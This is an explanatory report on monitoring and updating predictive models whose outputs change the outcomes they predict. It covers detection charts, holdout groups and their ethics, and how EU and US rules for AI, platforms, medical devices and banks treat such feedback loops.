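Reweighting makes the chart much slower to detect a fall in PPV. Suppose the required PPV is 70% and only 10% of flagged patients go untreated. An untreated patient who falls ill counts as ten correct predictions and lowers the sum by 9.3, while every other flagged patient raises it by 0.7. When the model meets the standard, the sum still doesn't drift up or down, but it fluctuates about 5.6 times as much as it would if nobody were treated. The limit therefore has to be about 5.6 times as high, and detecting the same fall takes about 5.6 times as many patients.

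The no-overconfidence standard avoids weights. For a prediction above 50%, the chart adds the predicted risk minus the outcome (1 or 0) minus δ. For a prediction below 50%, it adds the outcome minus the predicted risk minus δ. The chart compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment they received.

### How quickly the charts detected a decline

Combining three standards with two sources of data gives six procedures. Feng and colleagues tested them on simulated patients. They set the limits to allow false alarms in 10% of series over 4,000 time points. At time 500, the true risk either with the drug or without it changed by 10 or 20 percentage points for 40% of patients.

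| Standard | What ordinary records must satisfy | What randomised data must satisfy | Speed of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Reasons for treatment on record, and some patients of every kind both treated and untreated | A chance of each treatment for every kind of patient | Slowest |
| Subgroup | The same | The same | Intermediate |
| No overconfidence | Reasons for treatment on record | No such condition | Fastest |

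The gap between the no-overconfidence and subgroup standards was widest when the decline was small. The average standard did worst when the risks with the drug had changed, because some of its weights were then extreme. A chart that used raw PPV and NPV also performed poorly.

Randomised data did not always give a faster warning. When the model predicted that the drug would cut a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, the patient got it about 95% of the time in the simulated ordinary records and 73% of the time under randomisation. Randomisation sped up detection when the risks with the drug had changed, but slowed it down when the risks without the drug had changed, because untreated patients were more common in the ordinary records. A hospital that randomises treatment only to get faster alarms may therefore not get them.

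These rankings come from a favourable test, because two of the procedures' subgroups divided the population exactly where the decline occurred. A real hospital would rarely choose subgroups so well. Feng and colleagues favour the no-overconfidence standard, with randomised data if the hospital wants to limit the worst delays and with ordinary records if it values convenience. Either way, the hospital has to check before deployment that the model is well calibrated for every kind of patient, or an existing fault may appear on the chart as a new one.

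### Watching only untreated patients

A related method works for models that predict a single risk under standard care. In the nausea example, untreated patients did not represent the flagged group as a whole, but those with a risk of 80% still fell ill 80% of the time. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) therefore compare predictions with outcomes at each level of predicted risk, using only untreated patients and no weights.

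This gives valid results if clinicians have no unrecorded reasons for treating. It can also work if they do, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, if the risk among untreated patients with a given score is always 5 points lower than among all patients with that score, a 10-point rise among the untreated still means a 10-point rise overall.

The bias may not stay constant, because clinicians' trust in a model changes with experience. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest regularly repeating the test for whether predictions affect outcomes, which would help reveal such changes. Trust also determines which patients the monitoring data come from. In one of the 2022 simulations, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting clinicians, because few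 of those patients remained untreated. When risks changed as much among low-risk patients as among high-risk ones, trust made little difference to the alarm's timing.

### Retraining while the monitor runs

A model is harder to monitor if engineers keep retraining it, because the model itself keeps changing. In simulations with no drift, Feng and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 10% and retrained two kinds of model continually. A logistic regression triggered alarms in 10% or 16% of runs, depending on the scale used to measure errors. A more flexible tree-based model triggered them in 19% or 24%, because its predictions did not stay calibrated even after a standard correction.

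Retraining also delays alarms about real drift. After a large change, the typical alarm came 80 patients later than for a model that nobody updated. After a smaller change, retraining often repaired the model before the chart had enough data to trigger an alarm, and fewer than half of the runs produced one. A missing alarm is fine if the model has recovered. To check that it has, the hospital should use separate patients for retraining and monitoring, because a model may look better than it is when tested on outcomes it has just learned from.

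The study also applied the method to real surgical records. A fixed model for predicting nausea triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version adapted and stayed calibrated. This is encouraging evidence for drift with an outside cause, but it doesn't show how the method performs when the model itself creates a feedback loop.

### Five ways to update

After an alarm, the hospital has to choose which records to train the next model on. The table shows what a model trained on each set of records would predict for the patients whose risk is 80% without the drug, assuming the old model predicted untreated risk correctly.

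| Update | Prediction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 80% | Becomes outdated if risks change |
| Refit to all recent records (naive retraining) | 44% | Treats the old model's effect as part of the patients' risk |
| Record the treatment and model its effect | 80% without the drug, 40% with it | Needs complete records of treatments and the reasons for them |
| Refit to untreated patients only | 80% | Has few data on patients whom clinicians nearly always treat |
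| Refit to a holdout group | 60% | Some patients go without the model |

In the earlier simulations, naive retraining made predictions swing back and forth or settle on the wrong risks. Modelling the treatment avoids this and gives clinicians the most useful answer, but the records may not contain enough data to do it. Chislett and colleagues argue that most British healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record every intervention. Some influences are hard to record at all, such as how much a risk score contributed to a surgeon's decision to operate.

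Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that untreated patients do not form a natural holdout group. Clinicians saw those patients' scores and decided against treatment, sometimes for reasons missing from the records, as in the travel-sickness example. In a true holdout group, patients are chosen at random to go without a score, and clinicians treat them as they would if the model did not exist.

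Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that this advantage grows with the size of the population. With a holdout group, the total harm from imperfect predictions can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients per year. With naive retraining, no updating, or any other method that leaves a lasting error, the harm grows at least in proportion to N. If the population became eight times as large, harm would rise about fourfold with a holdout group and at least eightfold without one.

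The proof assumes that risks drift gradually, that a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of patients it learned from, and that harm is proportional to that error. It also assumes that nobody can work out from the records what the model changed, so a hospital with unusually complete treatment records might do as well without holding anyone out.

### How many people to hold out

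A larger holdout group makes the next model more accurate, but more people go without the current one. Suppose n of N patients are held out and the rest use the model trained on them. Let k be the rate of illness without a model, c the rate with a perfect model, and a/n the extra illness caused by learning from only n patients. The total number of cases is

nk + (N − n)(c + a/n).

Calculus gives the size with the fewest cases:

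n = √(aN/(k − c)).

The table uses invented values of N = 100,000, k = 10%, c = 8% and a = 5, for which the best size is 5,000.

| Held out | Cases among them | Cases among the rest | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 8,415 | 8,515 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 7,995 | 8,245 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 7,695 | 8,195 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7,245 | 8,245 |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | 6,015 | 8,515 |

Without any model there would be 10,000 cases. Holding out 4,000 people too few does as much damage as holding out 20,000 too many, so a hospital unsure of the numbers should lean towards a larger group, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also advise. The best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. A population four times as large needs only twice as many people held out, which halves each patient's chance of being held out.

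Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their own version of this calculation to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors can lower the risk with aspirin, and a score called ASPRE helps them decide who should take it. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, the best holdout group was about 10,300 of the 400,000 pregnancies over those five years, or 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,100 to 12,400). A method with fewer assumptions put it at about 13,300. They did not have the original patient data and used artificial data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size, so these figures are a guide to the likely scale more than to the exact number a health service should use.

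The calculation also assumes that the model does not affect care in the holdout group. Clinicians who see risk scores for most of their patients may learn which features raise the score and apply that knowledge to patients without scores. Assigning whole clinics to one group or the other would reduce this problem.

### The case against holdout groups

In the invented example, 500 of the 5,000 people held out fall ill. If the hospital had used a model as good as the one they help to train, 405 of them would have fallen ill. The hospital could have protected about 95 people but lets them fall ill, mostly for the benefit of others and perhaps without asking them.

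Researchers running medical trials usually justify withholding a treatment by equipoise, meaning uncertainty about whether it helps. Chislett and colleagues concede that this defence is mostly unavailable for a holdout group. If the score is known to help, the hospital is knowingly giving worse care to patients without it, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to use it on anyone. Equipoise exists at most when a hospital first introduces a model, so a holdout group is easiest to justify then.

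Defenders of holding patients out reply mainly that the alternatives also harm patients. An outdated or naively retrained model can underestimate risk for everyone, and the people it harms have not consented either. Held-out patients can still have every treatment, and their clinicians still use their own judgement. This reply is persuasive for a population as a whole, but it offers little to a held-out patient who falls ill. Drawing a new group at random for each update at least keeps the same people from bearing the risk every time.

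Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices better, but volunteers differ from other people, so the next model might work badly for groups that rarely volunteer. Holding out whole hospitals or regions gives neighbours the same care but makes that care depend on where people live. A simple random draw gives the best data, but it is normally done without individual consent, which Chislett and colleagues warn could damage trust in the health system.

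Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout group defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admission over the next year, but a gross violation of research ethics for the Epic Sepsis Model, even with consent. General practitioners see SPARRA's scores monthly and weigh them against much else they know, so withholding a score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its predictions for hospital patients every 15 minutes, and a missed warning could be fatal.

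A model whose warnings save lives also changes its own data the most, so the hospitals using it have the greatest need for a holdout group. Because withholding those warnings is often especially hard to justify, these hospitals have to rely on better records or on small random changes near the cutoff.

### What to log from the first day

Most of these methods depend on facts that are easy to record at the time and hard to recover later. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues urge developers to decide before deployment how they will update a model. Few developers seem to plan even for monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

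The log should record the model version for each prediction, because a 30% score from one version may describe a different kind of patient from a 30% score from the next. It should also include the score the clinician saw and when they saw it. Running the current model on old records can't replace this, because it produces scores that nobody acted on. For patients in a holdout group, the log should record that no score was shown, and for randomised decisions it should include the probability of each option.

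Recording each action taken and its time lets analysts estimate the chance of treatment and separate patients treated after an alert from those already under treatment. These records also show how often clinicians follow the model.

When clinicians override the model, they should record why. If several write "no history of travel sickness" when they withhold the drug from flagged patients, developers can add travel sickness history to the model and to the estimated chance of treatment. Reweighting can then give the right PPV, provided that some patients with such a history go untreated. In the earlier example all of them were treated, so the notes would not have corrected the 60% estimate, but they would have shown which patients it left out. Override notes cover only disagreements, but a clinician who agrees with an alert may also have a private reason for treating, so the hospital could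 ask for a reason in a small random sample of those cases.

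## What laws and regulators require

Organisations that keep such logs mostly do so by choice. European and American rules often require or recommend monitoring a model after release, and the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions feedback loops. But neither the Act nor the main rules for online platforms, medical devices and banks require an organisation to find out how much of the drift it sees was caused by its own model.

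### The AI Act and its moving dates

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

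These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products because technical standards were late.

The delay covers only Chapter III, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), so it does not apply to Article 72, which requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Article 72 probably has little effect yet, however, because Chapter III contains both the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

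A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using a 2026 credit model indefinitely without complying. It is unclear whether refitting the same model to new data would count as a significant change.

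### What Article 15(4) covers

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and mitigate any such feedback loop. This would clearly cover a hiring model that updates itself every week from recruiters' decisions, when recruiters mostly interview the applicants it ranks highest.

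A lender that retrains its model each January and freezes it in between is a harder case, because the Act does not define "continue to learn". The phrase could mean only systems that update themselves while in use, which would exclude the lender's model, or it could include any system whose provider retrains it on data from its own use. The broader reading fits the mathematics better, because in Perdomo and colleagues' analysis the feedback loop arises even though every model is frozen between rounds of retraining.

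Even on the narrow reading, Article 10 requires providers to examine training data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where outputs influence future inputs. This duty applies even if a system does not learn continuously, so the lender would have to examine each January's data. The lender might still miss a loop in which high interest rates increase defaults among all borrowers alike.

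A model that never retrains falls outside the feedback-loop rule, even if it changes its population. Its provider would still have general duties to manage foreseeable risks and maintain accuracy. But in the earlier radiotherapy example, the AUC rose as more patients died, so a provider that monitored only accuracy would have reported an improvement. The word "biased" narrows the rule further, because a self-fulfilling prediction can match the recorded outcomes exactly.

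Article 72 is broader in that monitoring must, where relevant, include a system's interactions with other AI systems. This could cover the interference between the kidney and mortality models in Vaid and colleagues' simulations.

When the European Union amended the Act, it also allowed more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". It states that this permission does not oblige deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias.

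Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Its main purpose is to prevent deception, but it could also help with feedback loops between generative models. Developers could use the marks to keep generated text out of training data, although marks on text are easy to remove.

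### Forecasts of crime

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, such as PredPol's. Article 15(4) may not apply to them either, because Annex III's list of high-risk police uses concerns people more than places. Yet these forecasts are the best-known example of the feedback loop that Article 15(4) describes.

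Even when a police system counts as high-risk, its provider may lack the data to detect a feedback loop. A recital of the AI Act excludes police forces' sensitive operational data from monitoring after sale. That data could include the patrol records needed for Ensign and colleagues' correction.

### Recommender systems

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to civic debate, minors or mental health. They must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and they must consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit.

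A platform could meet these requirements without measuring its own feedback loop. For example, it might report that divisive videos are popular and that it now shows them less prominently, without testing whether its earlier rankings made them popular.

The main advantage of the Digital Services Act is that it lets outsiders see some of the platforms' data. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. The Commission's 2025 rules on data access list the results of platforms' own A/B tests as an example of such data. These results could separate a ranking's effect from users' existing tastes, but only if the platform ran a suitable test, which researchers can't require. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this problem when studying Google by recruiting volunteers to install a browser extension.

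The AI Act can also apply to AI built into these platforms. According to a recital in the 2026 amendments, authorities need the company's consent to use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews significant changes to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. In 2022, Congress created an exception for changes made under a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has already approved. The agency's guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

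A plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain a model every year if its AUC on recent patients does not fall. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, the AUC barely changed while false positives kept rising, so a model like that could pass the test year after year without a new review. But the FDA could ask when it reviews the plan, before the first retraining, how the manufacturer will handle patients whose treatment the model influenced.

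In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered drift, what should trigger further evaluation, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance over time. The request did not propose new requirements.

The FDA's own scientists understand the problem. Five FDA employees co-wrote *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study of monitoring standards. The paper uses a model that predicts hospital readmission and lists several loops besides the obvious one, in which clinicians follow the model's recommendations. An insurer might change what it pays for a treatment according to a patient's predicted risk, which could alter doctors' decisions. Hospitals might also be more willing to readmit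 emergency patients whom the model had rated high-risk.

### Banks in the United States

In April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it as products, clients and market conditions change. These changes come mainly from outside the model, and the guidance does not mention the effect of the model's own decisions.

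This omission matters because the guidance suggests that a bank may adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model when outcomes differ from its predictions. In the earlier lending example, a bank that recalibrated its model to the latest defaults, and raised its interest rates to match, would follow the guidance while pushing the default rate from 6% towards 8%. A bank also learns nothing about the applicants it refused by comparing outputs with outcomes.

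The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including those two kinds. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

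### Four questions for each set of rules

| Rules | Must someone monitor? | Must they separate the model's effect from outside drift? | Who can see the data? | What follows an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Yes, provider and deployer, once the duties apply | No, but providers must limit biased loops in systems that keep learning | Provider, deployer and authorities | Correction, withdrawal or suspension, and reports of serious incidents |
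| EU Digital Services Act (largest platforms) | Yes, through yearly risk assessments and audits | No | Platform, auditors, regulators and approved researchers | Measures to reduce the risk, with fines for violations of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| FDA rules for devices | Manufacturers must track complaints and serious harm, but continuous checks of accuracy depend on the device | No | Mainly the manufacturer and the FDA | Reports to the FDA, and a correction or recall if needed |
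| US bank guidance | Recommended | No | Bank and its examiners | The bank may adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model |

The last column is risky because every entry in the third column is "no". Under the AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a system endangers people's health must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. In the earlier sepsis example, the AUC fell because treatment was preventing cases. If a hospital mistook that drop for a dangerous fault and suspended the model, those cases would start occurring again.

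Suspending a model is sometimes the right response. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes a sepsis model that was temporarily switched off after its alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic. That drift came from the pandemic rather than from the model's own effects.

Reports of serious incidents are unlikely to reveal a slow feedback loop. If a hospital withholds treatment because a model predicts that the patient will die, and the patient then dies, the record shows a correct prediction.

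### When no one sees the whole loop

The developer, the deployer and the people affected usually hold different parts of the evidence. A company that sells a sepsis model knows when it changed the model but may not know which patients were treated. The hospital knows which patients were treated but may not know that the model has changed. Patients may know how they were treated but not that a model scored them.

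*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers and imposes no duties. It found no agreement on who should be responsible for monitoring and lists this as an open question. It also found too little research on feedback loops between people and AI. Much of its discussion of feedback loops is about using customers' comments to improve a product, which is a different sense of the term. One participant asked how closer links between monitoring and intervention affect the monitoring of drift. Others did not know what the plan was after a monitor found something unusual.

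Under the AI Act, the provider runs the monitoring system, using data that deployers may supply. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and report problems. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits their purpose, of at least six months. Six months would be too short for a lender, since many borrowers default later. The logs also don't have to record what a clinician or loan officer did after seeing the score.

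A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then give the new provider technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. Providers must also have written agreements with the suppliers of their models and components, except for some open-source suppliers. These agreements could require suppliers to announce every model update, which would help providers distinguish the effects of a new version from those of other changes.

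Privacy rules, however, can limit what data organisations share. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Under Article 4a, an organisation that uses sensitive data to check for bias may not pass those data to others. A hospital could therefore calculate error rates by ethnicity and send the provider the totals, but not the patients' records.

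Supervision can be divided too. If a company builds a hiring system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office supervises the company, while national authorities supervise the employers that use the system. The AI Office and authorities in several countries may then each hold part of the evidence of a single feedback loop.

The people affected by a model's decisions have the least information about it. The AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of some decisions, and anyone can complain to an authority. But a rejected applicant can't tell from one explanation that thousands of similar refusals have removed a group from the training data. National bodies that protect fundamental rights are better placed to notice this, because they can obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises it.

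The provider is best placed to analyse a feedback loop that spans many deployers, because it can combine their results. Deployers have to record what people did with the scores, since nobody else can. An outside body needs access to both the provider's and the deployers' records, because a provider has little reason to publicise evidence that its model's accuracy is self-fulfilling.

### Should regulators require experiments?

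The main argument for requiring holdout groups or experiments is that ordinary records are often not enough to tell whether a model influences the outcomes it predicts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that the same data can be consistent with a model that has no influence and with one that has a great deal. An organisation could therefore comply fully with a rule that required only monitoring and still not know which kind of model it had.

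How long an experiment takes depends heavily on who has to run it. Detecting a rise in an outcome from 10% to 11% with 80% power takes about 29,500 cases in total. A hospital whose model flags 2,000 patients a year would need almost 15 years to collect them. A provider that supplies 50 such hospitals could do it in under four months if the hospitals shared their results. Requiring every deployer to run its own experiment would therefore burden small organisations and produce many inconclusive studies.

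The ethical objection is weakest at launch, when nobody yet knows whether the model helps. A hospital group can then introduce the model to its wards in random order and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting for it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models* reports such a trial, in which a digital early-warning system did not change deaths, intensive-care admissions or length of stay.

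The AI Act lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before release, generally with participants' informed consent. These tests can last up to six months and can be extended by another six. That is long enough to measure many immediate effects on patients, but too short to measure a feedback loop that develops over several retrainings.

Experiments also create privacy risks, because someone has to link each person's score, treatment and outcome. Removing names may not be enough, since the times and details of events can identify people. Ordinary monitoring needs much of the same information, so these risks are a stronger reason to limit access to the records than to avoid experiments.

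The same requirement would be hard to justify for both video rankings and intensive care. Regulators could instead require every provider of an important model to state, before launch, how it will separate the model's effect from changes with other causes. Random variation could be the default where mistakes are minor and reversible, as in the order of search results. Where random variation would endanger people, the provider could propose launching in stages or keeping complete treatment records, and would have to state which effects those methods could miss.
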